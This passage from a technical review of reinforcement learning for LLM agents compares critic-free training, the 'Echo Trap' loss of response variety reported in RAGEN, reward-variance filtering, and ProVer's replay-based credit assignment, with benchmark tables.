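Training can also work without either groups or a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took one rollout per task and subtracted the batch's mean reward. Training stayed stable for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model, but only with controls on policy drift and on the influence of long failed rollouts. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried Hou and colleagues' method without first training the critic. It beat GRPO on agent tasks but did worse on single-turn reasoning. They therefore used group-relative advantages until the critic had learned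 enough, then switched to single rollouts.

### The Echo Trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best early record of agents losing variety. The researchers trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on three small games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. In one game, the agent chose between two options with uncertain payoffs. Early in training it gave varied reasons for its choices, based on what the options' names might mean, but later it repeated nearly the same wording every time. The researchers called this the "Echo Trap", in which training keeps reinforcing phrases that once earned a reward.

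The variation in reward often fell well before performance did. In PPO training on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, reward variation dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. *RAGEN* also lists falling entropy as a sign of the trap, but its training curves don't consistently show this. Entropy declined steadily in a healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake and rose quickly or became erratic in two GRPO runs that collapsed, so low entropy alone would have been a poor warning of collapse.

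| Task | PPO compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Choice between two options | PPO collapsed later and scored higher |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | PPO collapsed later and scored higher |
| Frozen Lake | GRPO was more stable |
| WebShop | Both succeeded |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic gave steadier estimates in the first two games, but that random slips on the ice made the value of a position hard to predict. PPO's runs collapsed too, so the trap can occur without a group average. The critic delayed it in two games but did not prevent it. All the runs included a small entropy bonus.

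Training only on tasks with varied rewards helped more. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% avoided the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. *RAGEN-2* later proved that the error in a scaled update can become very large when rewards hardly vary, which offers one reason this filter works under GRPO.

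Later experiments also suggest that a critic is not necessary for stability. In Xu and colleagues' search experiments, REINFORCE stayed stable with neither a critic nor a group average. The *RAGEN* runs used 128 rollouts per step, which by Wei and colleagues' account is few enough for noise to favour PPO.

### Replaying from a single decision

A trainer can estimate the value of a situation by returning to it and letting the policy continue several times, which avoids training a critic. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes ProVer, a method that does this only around selected turns. A separate language model compares a successful rollout with failed ones and proposes up to four consecutive turns that may explain the success. The trainer restores the environment to just before those turns and samples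 eight continuations, then does the same from just after them. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the tokens in those turns receive the increase as a bonus.

Suppose 30% of continuations succeed when they start just before a precise search query, and 70% succeed when they start just after it. The query's advantage then increases by 0.4, while the rest of the rollout keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage. This could help when a low-reward strategy includes a few very good rollouts, because the extra credit goes to the step that made success more likely.

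The baseline was GRPO with centring but no scaling. A second version of GRPO used extra rollouts to match the number ProVer used for continuations.

| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO, extra rollouts | ProVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, ALFWorld | 84.1 | 84.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, WebShop | 42.5 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, search questions | 35.6 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ALFWorld | 93.8 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
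| Qwen3.5-4B, WebShop | 45.7 | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, search questions | 40.9 | 41.2 | 47.0 |

ProVer did best in every row, and extra rollouts alone hardly helped. Its gain depended on how the turns were chosen. When Jung and colleagues picked them at random for the larger model, the average over the three tasks was 59.7%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 64.4% for ProVer. The reported variation covers repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so the exact margins are uncertain. CriticSearch, in which a language model labels actions as good or bad without any replay, achieved about half of ProVer's gain on the larger model.

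These results are good evidence that more precise credit improves agents, but they do not show that it improves exploration. ProVer keeps the group average, and Jung and colleagues do not report how many strategies their agents used. The method also ignores negative estimates, which makes the bonuses too large. If a turn makes no difference and half of all continuations succeed, comparing eight samples from each side will still show an improvement about 40% of the time. The bonuses make a group's advantages sum to more than zero, which by Yu and colleagues' theorem lowers the logits of behaviours that the group did not sample. ProVer also has to start from a success, so it cannot help a strategy in a group where every attempt fails.
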